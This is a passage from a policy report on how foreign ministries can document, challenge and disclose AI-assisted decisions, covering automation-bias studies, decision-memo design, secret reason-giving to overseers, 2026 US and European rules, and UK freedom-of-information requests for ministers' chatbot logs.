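The advisers in both experiments gave an answer without reasons. Experiments elsewhere have mostly found that adding reasons does not help, although one might expect an official to read them and spot the flaw.

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) had people judge the sentiment of reviews and answer law school admission questions with help from an AI. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation, whether or not it was correct. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025) had 308 people answer factual questions with help from a language model. When the model explained its answers with supporting details, people relied more on both right and wrong answers. They relied less on wrong answers when the model also gave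 sources or when its explanation contradicted itself.

An explanation can lead officials to stop checking. A fluent paragraph on why the intercepted message justifies expulsion makes the recommendation look better supported, even if the message had little to do with the recommendation. If the paragraph links to the message, the official can check one against the other. Kahn and colleagues conclude from a review by Romeo and Conti (2025) that the designs that best reduce automation bias make people engage critically with the output and verify it independently. They also note that explanations that are simplistic or hard to read can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI.

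One way to make people engage with an AI's advice is to ask for their own answer first. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested this and other ways of interrupting quick agreement, using an AI that suggested ingredient changes for meals. The interruptions reduced overreliance more than simple explanations did, but people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most. A ministry that chooses its tools by user satisfaction, which the StateChat survey measured, may therefore reject the features that protect it from overreliance.

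All three experiments used members of the public and questions with a known answer. Diplomats know their subject better, which should help them notice a bad reason, but they can rarely look up whether an expulsion was right. Experiments in which diplomats use language models for real advice would be more useful than any of these.

A ministry can apply this most easily by having the officer write two or three lines of provisional advice before opening the model's recommendation. If the officer advises a private warning at ten o'clock and expulsion at eleven, after reading the recommendation, the head of department can ask what changed. The note also reveals influence from the model that the officer hasn't noticed and so wouldn't disclose.

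### What a usable decision memo contains

American intelligence analysts already have rules for explaining their judgements to people who have to act on them. Intelligence Community Directive 203, which predates language models, requires analysts to describe the quality and credibility of their sources, separate information from assumptions and judgements, explain their uncertainty, and consider alternatives. Where appropriate, they should also identify developments that would change how certain they are. The directive assigns probability ranges to words, so "likely" means 55 to 80 per cent. It also forbids analysts to put a likelihood and a level of confidence in the same sentence, because they can judge an event likely on weak evidence.

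Most of this applies whether a person or a model did the work. That is an advantage because an officer can follow it without first deciding how much AI is too much. But the directive governs intelligence products, not a desk officer's advice on what to do about them. It also assumes that the analyst knows where each judgement came from.

*The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models* (Fourie, Manicom and de Villiers-Botha, 2026) fills part of that gap with guidance for policymakers in general. CRAFT stands for control, rigour, accountability, fairness and transparency. Staff who follow the principles decide what the model is for and remain able to work without it. They check its output against original sources and name a specific person who answers for each decision it contributed to. They also look for groups and perspectives that the model has under-represented,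 and they disclose its use more fully as its role moves from wording to substance.

The two sets of rules cover different failures. An officer could satisfy CRAFT with a memo that gave no probability, mentioned no alternative and left the minister unable to tell what would change the advice. An analyst could satisfy the directive's standards on sources and uncertainty without revealing that a model had chosen which cables to read. Fourie and colleagues present no trial of their principles, whereas the experiments with sources and first answers give some support to checking originals and keeping control of the work. A memo for the two diplomats could combine both sets, as in this invented example:

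| Part of the memo | What the officer writes |
|---|---|
| AI's contribution | The model ranked the options and drafted paragraphs 3 to 5. My own first view, before I read its ranking, was a private warning. |
| Sources | Paragraph 3 rests on the intercepted message and the police report. The links open each at the passage cited. |
| Confidence and its basis | It is likely that the diplomat offered money. Our confidence in this is low, because the police may have begun their surveillance on the strength of the message. |
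| Options discarded | A private warning to the ambassador, because it might let the network continue. Expelling one diplomat, because the file ties both to the same contact. |
| What would reverse the advice | Proof that the message is forged. Without the message and the police report, the model recommended expulsion in 30 runs of 100, down from 82. |
| Who answers for it | The head of department, by name, who has read both documents and can withdraw the memo. |

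The officer should base the confidence line on where the documents came from and whether they are independent, and must not base it on the model's own behaviour. A recommendation that appears in 82 of 100 runs is fairly stable, but this does not mean there is an 82 per cent probability that the diplomat offered a bribe or that expulsion is wise. A model that has misread the file may misread it every time.

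A model asked for three options may supply one serious proposal and two that nobody would choose. The memo then looks balanced, but the minister has no real choice. In the border case, the only rejected option worth knowing about was the second-best. The officer should therefore give the strongest rejected option and the reason for rejecting it, and the named person should be willing to defend that reason.

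Naming a person helps only if that person has the time and authority to stop the memo. A head of department who approves forty memos a day can give little scrutiny to each one. The last row requires only that the named person has read the two central documents, which is realistic and specific enough to check.

### Where AI enters before anyone starts writing

The British pilot of AI research tools shows a limit to labelling the passages that a model wrote. Ten researchers used the tools between October 2024 and April 2025 on reports for the Foreign Office, mostly evidence reviews that take six days. They used the chat tool, which ran on models such as GPT-4, most often to clarify the scope of the question and for preliminary reading, and much less for writing. Avis and the other researchers had agreed not to use AI to generate text for the reviews, so no passage would have carried a label.

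But how a problem is scoped can greatly affect the decision. If an officer asks a model how to frame the problem of the two diplomats and gets back a list of ways to punish espionage, the officer may never ask whether the espionage happened. Under the CRAFT rule, this use of AI is a contribution to substance and calls for fuller disclosure, but a busy officer could easily think of it as a chat before the real work. The line on AI's contribution should therefore cover who or what framed the question.

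The researchers judged the tools "ideal" for four of the nineteen reports, "tolerable" for one, "superficial" for eleven and "no use" for three. They were happiest about speed, on which 44 per cent of their comments were positive and 6 per cent negative. On quality, 22 per cent were positive and 28 per cent negative, with the rest mixed. The property that matters most for a challenge is whether users can trace and confirm a tool's information. The chat tool did worst on this, with 38 per cent of comments negative, compared with 11 per cent for a specialised research assistant. But the research assistant favoured well-cited papers, typically by academics in the Global North, so a reader could verify every source and still miss what scholars in the country concerned had written.

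These are opinions from ten people, and nobody produced the same reviews without AI for comparison. The tools are also old. Avis cites Haman and Školník, who found in 2023 that two-thirds of the papers ChatGPT offered them did not exist, but two years later recommended its Deep Research tool for the same job. Current models would probably invent fewer sources and give better answers. They might not influence the question any less, since people have more reason to consult a better model at the start.

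The pilot also prohibited researchers from uploading documents, for legal and confidentiality reasons, so it provides little evidence about using AI to summarise a file of cables, which is closer to what a desk officer does. The Foreign Office could test this by repeating the pilot on old cables, with some officers working without AI.

### Challenge from inside the ministry

Even when a memo makes a challenge possible, someone has to make it. This can be the job of a red team, a group that attacks a plan or argues against a judgement. In the case of the two diplomats, the team might look for evidence that a third state forged the message to cause a quarrel. It needs the decision record as well as the memo, because the memo leaves out whatever was cut during drafting. The team can use a model to suggest objections, but an objection should count only if it leads to a document or fact that the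 officer had missed.

A second analysis made without AI is a stronger check on omissions. Another officer reads the original cables, without the summary, and writes a recommendation before comparing the two analyses. Giving the file to a different model takes less work but is less independent, since the two models may share training data and faults. The officer without AI will make mistakes too, so a disagreement shows the minister where to look but not who is right. The exercise also preserves officials' ability to work without the model, which Fourie and colleagues fear they will lose.

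Reading only part of the file saves time but is a poor way to catch rare omissions. Two of the sixty embassy cables contained hints that the detainees might be released. An officer who reads fifteen cables at random has a 44 per cent chance of seeing at least one of the two (1 − (45 × 44)/(60 × 59)). With thirty cables, the chance rises to 75 per cent. Searching all sixty for words such as "release" would probably do better in less time, though it would miss a hint phrased differently.

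Red teams and second analyses depend on managers who want them, but State Department staff whose managers don't can still send their objections to senior officials through the Dissent Channel. The channel grew out of a right to dissent that the department established in February 1971, according to the American Foreign Service Association's *The State Department Dissent Channel*. In *Dissent Channel* (1998), the department promised "serious, high-level review and response" to dissent on substantive policy.

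Few people use it. The Foreign Service Journal (2023) counted 404 messages from 1972 to 2017 in the department's retired files, or about nine a year. Its effects are also uncertain. The Foreign Service Journal (2026) reports that a message against dismantling USAID, the American foreign aid agency, prompted congressional inquiries. Ten of the message's authors received an award from the diplomats' union, but the government still closed the agency.

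The channel fits AI-assisted decisions only partly. An officer could use it to oppose expelling the diplomats, but might have more trouble using it to complain that a chatbot drops rare reports. The channel has come to deal only with foreign policy and its implementation, while complaints about management go elsewhere, and the omission of inconvenient cables by a tool is arguably a matter of both policy and management. Someone who sees only the finished memo also can't object to an omission they don't know about.

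The State Department's internal dissent channel still exists on paper. The department's manual allows staff to dissent "without fear of pressure or penalty", and its *Review of official and personal capacity public communications* (2026), revised in September, exempts dissent messages from the review that applies to public statements. The department also tells recruits that the channel exists.

Officials may not dare to use it. New staff no longer hear about it in orientation, according to a New York Times report retold in AlterNet's *US diplomatic capacity is being 'decimated from within' as morale plummets*. A Politico report, also retold by AlterNet, describes fear of voicing even basic disagreements and promotion criteria that include "fidelity" to the administration's goals. According to Particle News' *Union Says US Diplomats Are Withholding Candid Analysis*, the union said that some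 diplomats abroad had been recalled after sending unwelcome analysis. The department replied that Secretary of State Marco Rubio values candid insights but will not tolerate officials who use their positions to undermine policy.

The president of the American Foreign Service Association writes in *Trust is Gone* (2026), the union's survey report on the state of the service, that diplomats must be able to speak candidly without wondering whether it will end their careers. The union is in open conflict with the administration, and people with grievances may be more willing to answer its survey. But even a mistaken belief that dissent is dangerous is enough to keep people quiet.

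This kind of fear makes AI advice harder to challenge. If the model's recommendation matches what the minister is known to want, an officer who questions it appears to be questioning the minister. Accepting it is safe because the officer can point to the tool. A ministry can reduce the risk by giving a second analyst the duty of challenging the recommendation, so that they don't have to volunteer to disagree.

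### When there is no time

Officials may not have time for this kind of challenge in a crisis. A minister with an hour to respond to a border clash can't wait for a red team, and a ministry that insists on one may lose the chance to decide. Delay can be the worst option, for example when citizens are waiting for a warning to leave a country.

People in Horowitz and Kahn's harder rounds changed their answers about 3.5 percentage points more often after AI advice, and 4 points more often after human advice. Pressure seems to make people rely more on advisers, whether AI or human, which is a reason for better checks in a crisis and also explains why people skip them. But the effect was small. The harder rounds also combined less time with hidden features and always came last, so the experiment can't show how much of the effect came from time pressure. Payne's war games suggested that a deadline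 may affect the model's advice too.

Much of the work can happen before the crisis. The ministry can test the model on old files, choose who will answer for urgent advice, and build the memo template into the tool so that links to sources appear automatically. In the hour itself, the officer then only has to record a first view and the strongest rejected option, and search for documents that contradict the recommendation. Reading all sixty cables at three minutes each would take one officer three hours, but a foreign ministry in a crisis usually has four officers, who could divide the cables and finish in 45 minutes.

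When a decision must be made in minutes, there is no time for a second analysis, and probably not for most of the memo. The ministry can limit the model to finding and translating documents, so that a person still compares the options. The drawback is that the model might sometimes have found the right answer first, as the Vincennes's computer did. That is easier to accept when the minister can choose a reversible step. Recalling an ambassador for consultations, for example, gives officials time to read the cables, and the minister can still order an expulsion the next day.

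## Giving secret reasons to legislators, inspectors and courts

Suppose the minister expels the two diplomats and freezes the bank account of a foreign businessman named in the file as the source of the bribe. The minister can't cite the intercepted message in public, because the other government would learn that someone is reading its communications. But the minister can explain both decisions to people cleared to hear the secret, such as a legislative committee, an inspector or a judge. How useful that explanation is depends on what they can check.

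### What secret reasons can do

*Secret Reason-Giving* (Deeks, 2020) shows that American law already requires the executive branch to give some of its reasons in secret. A president who tells only a few members of Congress about a covert action (a foreign operation in which the United States hides its role) must explain in writing why the others can't know. In 2017 Congress required the executive to justify any change to its rules on using military force, and allowed it to put part of the justification in a classified annex. People whose assets the government has frozen can challenge the freeze in court, where the government may show the judge classified evidence that they and their lawyers never see.

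The committee or judge then stands in for everyone who can't hear the reasons. The businessman has to trust the judge to test the government's case for him, which Deeks calls "transitive trust". She admits that these substitutes are imperfect. A judge might accept that the freeze was legal without asking whether it was fair, as the public would have.

Most secret reasons stay within the executive branch, where officials give them to superiors, subordinates and colleagues in other agencies. Officials also give secret reasons to allied governments. Deeks adds two imagined audiences, a later administration that reads the archive and a public that reads a leak. A former CIA lawyer described applying "the Washington Post test", which meant considering how Americans would view a covert programme if the newspaper reported it. Inside government, colleagues in other agencies may be the hardest audience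 to satisfy, because they know the facts and often want a different outcome.

Deeks argues that having to give reasons improves a decision even if no outsider hears them. Officials who must write down their reasons have to slow down, consult more people and notice legal limits, and other offices can then criticize the draft. Giving reasons also commits officials to applying them in later cases. If the minister writes that offering money to a defence official is grounds for expulsion, somebody will quote that sentence when an ally's diplomat does the same. A written rule would also help when a model's advice changes with the country's name, because officials could compare its recommendations with the rule.

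Deeks's comparison is with giving no reasons at all, and she accepts that public reasons are almost always better.

### Where secret reasons fail

The people who hear secret reasons are sometimes too ready to agree with them. For several years, officials relied on secret Justice Department memos that approved harsh interrogation methods. Deeks also cites the 2003 decision to disband the Iraqi army, in which the officials who heard the reasons were a poor substitute for the public.

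A duty to give reasons can also become a formality. An official who classifies a document can meet the requirement by just citing "section 1.4(b)" of the relevant order. Lawyers from different agencies sometimes agree that an operation is lawful but disagree about why, so they settle on the simplest statement they can all accept. The government can assure the public that it debates such matters carefully, but the public has no way to check.

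Overseers may already receive more reasons than they can examine. In 2012 the CIA's general counsel said that the agency averaged more than two written submissions and two live appearances a day before the intelligence committees.

It also matters whether an explanation is given in person or in writing. In August 2020 the director of national intelligence, John Ratcliffe, curtailed in-person briefings to Congress on election security and offered written updates instead. Deeks (2020), in *The Importance of Giving Reasons (Even in Secret)*, objected that Congress would be unable to press Ratcliffe to explain more than he chose to write. In the expulsion case, a written update might truthfully report that intercepted evidence showed an attempt to buy secrets, but at an in-person briefing a committee member could ask whether the minister would have expelled the diplomats without the message.

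### What changes when a model did part of the work

In 2020, an official who owed Congress written reasons, or someone on the official's staff, had to think of them. A language model can now write two persuasive pages on why the message justified expulsion, even if nobody in the ministry weighed it. Much of the benefit Deeks describes comes from working out the reasons, so a ministry that leaves the writing to a model loses much of that benefit. She prefers written reasons to oral ones because they leave a record and tie each reason to a person. This is still a good argument for requiring them, but oral questioning is now more valuable than it was, because a minister who signs a page written by a model will struggle to answer follow-up questions without having understood it.

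The official may also be unable to vouch for the model at all, a problem that Deeks's book *The Double Black Box* (2025) addresses. According to the Miller Center's *Losing public law values*, an excerpt from the book, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence misunderstood how the National Security Agency's surveillance tools worked and misled the court that supervises them. That case involved simpler technology than AI, and Deeks expects such errors to become common with neural networks. A government lawyer will have trouble finding out what data a contractor used to train a model, or whether it was obtained unlawfully.

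Engineers also make choices that lawyers never see. In *The Double Black Box* (Rozenshtein, Deeks and Patja, 2025), a podcast interview about the book, Deeks describes an experiment in which 52 programmers turned a speed limit into code. One group followed the letter of the law, another its intent and a third a detailed specification. The three groups' programs issued very different numbers of tickets for the same drivers. The programmers had to decide, for example, whether speeding twice within a few miles was one offence or two. A ministry's system instructions contain similar choices, such as how strongly to favour recent cables.

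The minister may therefore tell the committee in good faith that the file pointed to expulsion, without knowing how much that depended on the country's name. The committee may be unable to find out either. Legislators may not know that officials used AI to produce an important intelligence report, an example from Deeks that Patel (2025) retells in *Peering into the ‘Double Black Box’ of National Security and AI*. Even if they do know, they need the logs, which the ministry may have deleted after 90 days, and a member of staff who can interpret them. They may also need to use a model that the vendor has since withdrawn.

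Rozenshtein, who also teaches law, objected in the interview that people are opaque too, and often give false reasons without realising it. Deeks replied that Congress can call in the treasury secretary and keep asking questions until it gets closer to the truth, which would be harder with a machine. Both points are sound, and they suggest checking ministers and models in different ways. A committee can question a minister, whose decision can't be rerun. With a model, it can have someone repeat the run, and should give little weight to the model's written explanation of its own reasons.

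This creates a problem for one of Deeks's suggestions. She proposes that committees regularly ask officials what explanation the system gave, so that agencies have an incentive to obtain systems that produce explanations. Agencies could easily meet that demand with plausible text, and Deeks warns that a system's explanations may be made up. The committee would learn more by asking what happened when a technician removed the message and ran the model again. An agency that expected this question would have a reason to save its prompts and keep the model version available.

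### Deeks's remedies and her critics

In Just Security's *The Double Black Box*, Deeks's main proposal is that Congress regulate high-risk national security AI through a statute modelled on the covert action law. The president would personally approve high-risk uses, on the advice of several agencies and their lawyers, and would notify Congress. Other proposals in the book include a joint congressional committee on AI, an independent board of experts with access to secrets, and a ban on AI in nuclear command and control. Deeks also sees allied governments as a check, because they can ask how American systems work before agreeing to cooperate.

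Presidential approval would not cover most of what foreign ministries do. Deeks told Rozenshtein that she uses "high-risk AI" primarily to mean tools that can kill people or lead to their detention, though she also worries about cyber operations that could start a conflict. A chatbot that summarises sixty cables does none of this directly. A president who approved the chatbot once would also not find out about the two cables it later left out. The duty to notify Congress is the more useful part of the proposal for diplomacy.

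Patel, who works on national security and civil liberties at the Brennan Center, agrees that reporting to Congress would be an improvement but doubts that the covert action model will fit. A covert action is a discrete event that a president can report, while an AI system may run all day in the background. She also asks whether members of Congress and their staff have the expertise to evaluate the reports. Her first objection is serious for a tool as widely used as StateChat, because notices about each use would be worthless. Congress could instead require the department to report when AI had ranked or summarised the evidence for a decision to impose sanctions, expel a diplomat or change its position on a treaty. This would produce far fewer notices, though officials would still have to recognise and admit that AI had contributed.

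Patel's doubts about expertise are harder to answer. She proposes that Congress set minimum staffing for the agencies' internal oversight offices and make those offices report directly to its committees. Deeks observes in the book that the only substantive rules on the executive branch's national security AI are those the branch has imposed itself, and Patel wanted to know what Deeks thinks of them. Patel thinks that Deeks's reforms build mostly on existing mechanisms and that the risks justify considering bolder reforms.

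At a discussion of the book in September 2025, Georgetown law professor Martin Lederman criticized relying on the executive to check itself. According to the Virginia Law Weekly's *Panel Discusses Professor Deeks’s New Book, The Double Black Box*, he argued that intelligence staff now have to give the president the intelligence he wants or lose their jobs, so the executive's own lawyers can't act as a check. Rozenshtein added that a president could use AI to monitor whether employees follow his priorities. If they are right, the reasons officials give one another will improve decisions less than Deeks argued in 2020, because colleagues who fear dismissal won't criticize a draft.

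Lederman also questioned whether AI, if generally accurate, differs in kind from intelligence agencies' other secret techniques. The point is fair for a tool with a measurable error rate, such as one that counts ships in satellite images. It is less convincing for a model that recommends an expulsion, because nobody can score the recommendation as right or wrong.

### American rules in late 2026

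In her July 2025 review, Patel hoped to build on President Biden's October 2024 *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*. By her account, it required agencies to compile annual inventories of AI systems with a high impact on rights and safety. It also required oversight staff to report to the heads of their agencies each year and publish as much as practicable. Patel wanted agencies to publish unclassified summaries of the inventories too.

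Less than eleven months later, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, rescinded the 2024 memorandum and its "associated guidance". In a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), the administration complained of "ideological mandates" and dangerous dependence on single vendors. The 2024 memorandum no longer binds agencies as presidential policy, but any inventories they compiled under it should still exist as records, and a committee could ask for them.

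The new memorandum gave the budget director and the Committee on National Security Systems 90 days, until 3 September, to write a policy on AI in national security systems, including reporting requirements. Trump re-established the committee that June, according to *Trump Releases National Security Systems Cybersecurity Policy* (Edwards, 2026). The memorandum doesn't specify who should receive the reports or whether agencies must keep inventories. An overseer who wants to find out should start by asking for the policy and the classified annex due on the same day.

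Under the memorandum, commanders and heads of agencies remain "responsible and accountable" for protecting civil liberties. It mentions neither Congress nor inspectors general, so the accountability it describes is to superiors in the chain of command, up to the president. It also includes the standard clause that it creates no right anyone can enforce in court. Committees and inspectors keep the powers that statutes give them, because a president can't repeal a statute by memorandum. This supports Deeks's argument for putting duties to give reasons into law, where a new administration can't remove them on its own.

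Reactions to the change differed. The privacy group EPIC, in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), dismissed the memorandum's commitment to constitutional rights as lip service. Klare, in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (2026), saw the memorandum and an executive order from the same week as a turn towards caution. The memorandum's text on secure and reliable systems gives some support to Klare's reading, but the memorandum gives outside overseers very little.

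Two of the memorandum's provisions could still help committees. Agencies must ensure that no company can materially modify an AI system they depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. If agencies apply this properly, they will have a record of model changes that a committee could request. The memorandum also gave defence and intelligence officials until 3 October to submit standard methods for testing AI. A committee could ask whether anyone had used them to test the tool behind a particular decision.

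*Secrecy Surrogates*, an earlier article by Deeks, named technology companies, states and allies as additional checks on secret operations. The new memorandum directs agencies to ensure, by contract or other means, that no company can disable or prevent the use of such a system. Agencies must also terminate contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy, subject to limited waivers. There are good reasons not to let a supplier switch off a government's tools during a crisis, but a supplier that objects to how an agency uses its model now has less leverage to act as a check.

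StateChat probably falls outside the new policy, because the department has approved it only for unclassified material. The budget office's ordinary rules for government AI would then apply. If an officer moved the expulsion file to a classified system to include the intercepted message, the national security policy would probably govern the same task. The rules would depend on how secret the evidence was, even though the consequences for the two diplomats would be the same.

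### National security exclusions in Europe

European law also leaves gaps. The EU's AI Act doesn't apply to systems that people sell or use "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". If a foreign ministry uses the same chatbot to summarise trade reports and intelligence, the chatbot isn't used only for national security, so the ministry can't assume that the exclusion covers it.

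However, being covered by the Act may make little difference. Its most demanding duties apply to a list of high-risk uses, which includes assessing visa applications but not advising a minister on sanctions, expulsions or treaties. A ministry might therefore have to document and supervise its visa tool closely but do much less for the tool used in the expulsion decision. For most diplomatic work, the list's omission of foreign policy probably matters more than the national security exclusion.

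The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which countries outside Europe can also join, is broader in subject but easier to avoid. It leaves out national defence entirely and doesn't require governments to apply it to activities that protect their national security interests, though those activities must still be consistent with international law, including human rights law, and respect democratic institutions. Ordinary diplomacy is not excluded, but a government that expels two people for espionage will naturally describe that as national security, and the convention creates no court that could reject that description.

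### What each overseer can demand

Committees, inspectors general and courts have different powers. The table applies American law to the expulsion and the freeze.

| What the overseer wants | Committee | Inspector general | Court reviewing the freeze |
|---|---|---|---|
| The decision-maker's account | Can ask questions in closed session, if the official attends | Can interview officials | Usually gets a written declaration |
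| Prompts, outputs and logs | Can request or subpoena them, but may have to bargain | Has a statutory right to the agency's records | Sees the record that the government files |
| The vendor's records | Can subpoena them | Can subpoena documents | Rarely sees them |
| A rerun without the message | Can press the department to do it | Can ask auditors to do it, if the version still exists | Could ask for one, but is unlikely to |
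| A different outcome | Can seek a change in funding or law | Can only recommend one | Can set the freeze aside |

Committees have the widest powers and use them unevenly. In the 1970s the Senate's Church Committee investigated years of secret intelligence activity, and Congress later passed the law that now governs foreign intelligence surveillance. Closed briefings sometimes change minds. Deeks reports that classified briefings on sending troops to Bosnia in 1995 reversed at least one senator's opposition. But after a briefing on the 2018 airstrikes in Syria, senators complained that the administration had no overall strategy. None of these cases depended on a model's output, and there is no well-known case of a committee obtaining the prompts behind a diplomatic decision.

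A single legislator can do much less than a committee. Senator Elizabeth Warren called for hearings after the June memorandum, according to The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster, protect models from China*, but the committee's chair normally decides whether to hold them. Responsibility is also split between the foreign relations committees, which oversee the State Department, and the intelligence committees, which oversee the agencies that would have intercepted the message. Each could examine half of the expulsion and assume that the other had checked the rest. Deeks warns that an administration might also arrange its activities so that they fall to the committee that asks the fewest questions.

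An inspector general, who audits an agency from inside it, is better placed to read logs. In 2020 the Defense Department's inspector general reported that several parts of the department and two contractors had not consistently protected the data in their AI projects, which shows that an inspector can examine AI work at a supplier as well as in the agency. The same year, the State Department's inspector general reviewed an emergency declaration that had let arms sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates bypass congressional review. The inspector general found that the declaration met the legal requirements but that the department had not fully assessed the risk to civilians, and did not judge whether the sales were good policy. An inspector could treat the expulsion the same way, checking whether anyone had tested the model, kept the output and looked for signs of forgery, and leaving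 the choice itself to the minister.

The main weakness of inspectors is that they depend on the president. Trump dismissed about seventeen of them in January 2025, including the State Department's. A successor who wants to keep the job may hesitate to audit a tool that the White House has told agencies to adopt quickly.

Courts can do the most for the businessman and probably nothing about the expulsion. American judges often avoid foreign affairs cases by ruling that the question belongs to the elected branches, that the person suing has no standing or that the dispute is not ready for a court. When they do hear such cases, they usually defer to the executive. Scholars disagree about whether this is changing. Deeks suggested that courts could take a "hard look" at whether an agency's reasons were logical, but thought this unlikely. In the interview with Rozenshtein, she had little hope for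 courts, but thought judges might push developers to make their systems easier to explain by refusing to accept "I don't know" as an answer about an algorithm.

Judges have tested secret reasons before. In a 2011 ruling made public in 2013, the foreign intelligence surveillance court rebuked the National Security Agency over one of its programmes. In *Kadi v. Geithner* (2012), a federal judge read the classified file behind the freezing of a man's assets and found that the government had substantial reasons to believe he was financing terrorists.

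A judge who did the same for the businessman would read the file the ministry had assembled. If a model had chosen thirty documents from three thousand, the judge could check whether those thirty supported the freeze. But the judge would not see the bank record showing that the money came from someone else, because it was among the other 2,970. To reduce this risk, the judge could require the government to state in its secret declaration whether AI had selected the evidence and whether an official had searched the remaining documents for anything in the businessman's favour.

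## Explaining the decision to the public

A judge may read a secret declaration about the businessman's money, but the public will probably hear only that the minister has expelled two diplomats for spying. Citizens can argue about the expulsion and consider it when they vote, but they can learn what AI contributed only from what the ministry chooses to publish and what they can obtain by asking.

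Britain's Freedom of Information Act gave the public an enforceable right to request information from more than 100,000 public bodies (Worthy, 2025, *Freedom of Information*). According to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), this right covers the prompts that officials write for work. The first well-known test of this involved a minister's own chatbot.

### Asking for a minister's chatbot logs

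In January 2025 someone asked the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) for the full ChatGPT history of Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary. The department refused on 11 February. According to DSIT's *Response* (2025), the ChatGPT export mixed Kyle's private conversations with his official ones, and only the official ones count as held by the department under the Freedom of Information Act. The department calculated that separating them would cost more than £600, or 24 hours of work, the limit above which it may refuse a request. But it suggested a narrower request that it could meet, for a plain text copy of the prompts and answers from Kyle's official work.

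Someone sent a request in those words the same day, and DSIT published the text in its *Response* of 11 March 2025. Kyle had asked which podcasts would suit a minister with his responsibilities and which of them had the most listeners. He had also asked what digital inclusion means and why small and medium-sized British businesses were slow to adopt AI, and had requested simple explanations of antimatter and quantum physics.

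Only the last question comes close to policy. ChatGPT gave ten reasons and cited no sources, and its suggestions included government grants and training programmes. The published text omits the dates and the model version, so readers can't tell whether Kyle read the answer before or after deciding anything about business support, or what officials had told him on the subject. But outsiders could at least judge the questions. The software developer Simon Willison used one as an example of a poorly considered prompt (Willison (2025), in *Tips on prompting ChatGPT for UK technology secretary Peter Kyle*).

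Requests for other ministers' logs failed. In March 2025, somebody asked for four more DSIT ministers' official prompts to ChatGPT "and other generative AI systems". In its *Response* of 10 April, DSIT refused the request as vexatious, a legal category that covers even honest requests if they would place a "grossly oppressive burden" on the department. It said it had found a substantial volume of material, with potentially exempt information scattered through it. Yet in another *Response* published that day, DSIT told a different requester that its other ministers had not used ChatGPT in an official capacity.

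Both replies could be true, because the refused request also covered tools such as Copilot. The search may instead have picked up documents about the controversy over Kyle's logs. DSIT described some of what it found as "unrelated to the issue" of Kyle's ChatGPT history, which the request had not mentioned. It also advised the requester to narrow a part of the request about an email, but there was no such part. A citizen would have to ask again to find out which explanation is right. The department also refused a wider request for the chatbot records of all government ministers (DSIT's *FOI2025-00262* (2025)).

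Judging by these cases, a request is more likely to succeed if it is limited to one minister, one tool, official use and a short period. Even a narrow request about foreign policy may fail, since the Act also protects information whose release would harm international relations or national security.

### When the department won't identify the tool or release its tests

The British government used AI to help analyse submissions to its Strategic Defence Review, which began in 2024. More than 1,700 people and organisations, including allied governments, had sent over 8,000 answers totalling 2.2 million words. Army Technology asked which AI program the review was using, which company owned it and what the contract was worth. The review's secretariat withheld all three, saying disclosure "would likely prejudice current and future strategy development and operational capability". It did say that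 the program ran in a closed cloud environment with no connection to wider networks.

There is a reasonable case for keeping the program's name secret, since a hostile state that knew it could practise writing submissions that the program would treat favourably. The public would also learn little from the name. Someone who had sent in an answer would learn more from the share of submissions that the summaries left out. The review team could have measured that share with modest effort, since one person reading 250 words a minute could read all 2.2 million words in about 147 hours, or roughly four working weeks. Publishing the result would not have revealed the supplier.

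The government has also withheld information about the Home Office's evaluation of AI tools for processing asylum claims, and on 8 June 2026 the ICO ruled that it could (*Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)*, 2026). The ICO accepted that the information related to the formulation of government policy and that part of it had been provided in confidence. Six months earlier, it had accepted the policy ground for a data protection assessment of a Home Office facial matching project (2025). A foreign ministry could use the same ground to withhold tests like those described earlier, because it can plausibly describe most of what it does as forming policy.

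In another case, the Home Office was asked about its use of ChatGPT and said it held no information. The regulator accepted this in December 2025 on the balance of probabilities. The answer could mean that nobody in the department uses ChatGPT, or that people use it and keep no records.

### What a public register shows and what it leaves out

Citizens can find some information without requesting it. British departments must publish a standard record of certain algorithmic tools, and the Foreign Office has published one for the system that sorts its correspondence. Its December 2025 record is unusually detailed. It names the supplier, lists fourteen models, half of which run on GPT-4.1 or its smaller version, and gives an average volume of 30,540 emails a month since March 2024.

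The entry also gives accuracy figures, which a less open department might have left out. The model that decides whether to forward an email, send a standard reply or log it as a case is right about 60 per cent of the time. If that rate held for all the mail, the model would misdirect about 12,200 emails a month. One figure in the entry puts the previous model's accuracy at about 34 per cent, but another, apparently for the same model, puts it at 73 per cent. Staff can overrule the tool, and the ministry says they review every email after sorting, so the errors are in the first sort, not in the replies.

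The entry gives enough detail for citizens to ask good questions. The tool relies on Microsoft's content filter, and the ministry classes any email the filter blocks as offensive, though staff can then review it by hand. An email describing a massacre might well trigger such a filter. A campaign group that had organised ten thousand emails about a war could ask how many were classed as offensive and how many of those somebody read.

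But the register covers few of the tools that matter most for foreign policy. The UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* (2024) requires departments to publish a record of any tool that significantly influences decisions with a public effect or deals directly with the public. It generally excludes models that support broad policy-making. It also excludes ad hoc use of language models by individual officials, such as using Copilot to summarise meetings. Copilot is the only generative AI tool that the Foreign Office has cleared for its staff, so the register may contain nothing about the use of AI in the ministry's policy advice, even though it gives details about the use of AI for the ministry's mailbox.

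A tool that ranked people for sanctions should pass the first test, since the policy counts effects on individuals of any nationality, wherever they live. So should a tool that summarises public submissions for officials who then make decisions, which is close to what the defence review's program did. But a department can leave out anything it could refuse to release under freedom of information law. It can publish nothing if the tool's existence is secret, though the policy expects this to be rare. So someone who finds no entry for a sanctions tool can't conclude that the ministry doesn't have one.

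Australia requires each agency to publish a statement about its use of AI rather than a record for each tool. Researchers found that many of these statements were hard to locate or contained little information (ADM+S, *Government AI transparency statements hard to find, new report finds*, 2026).

### What the public did with a published formula

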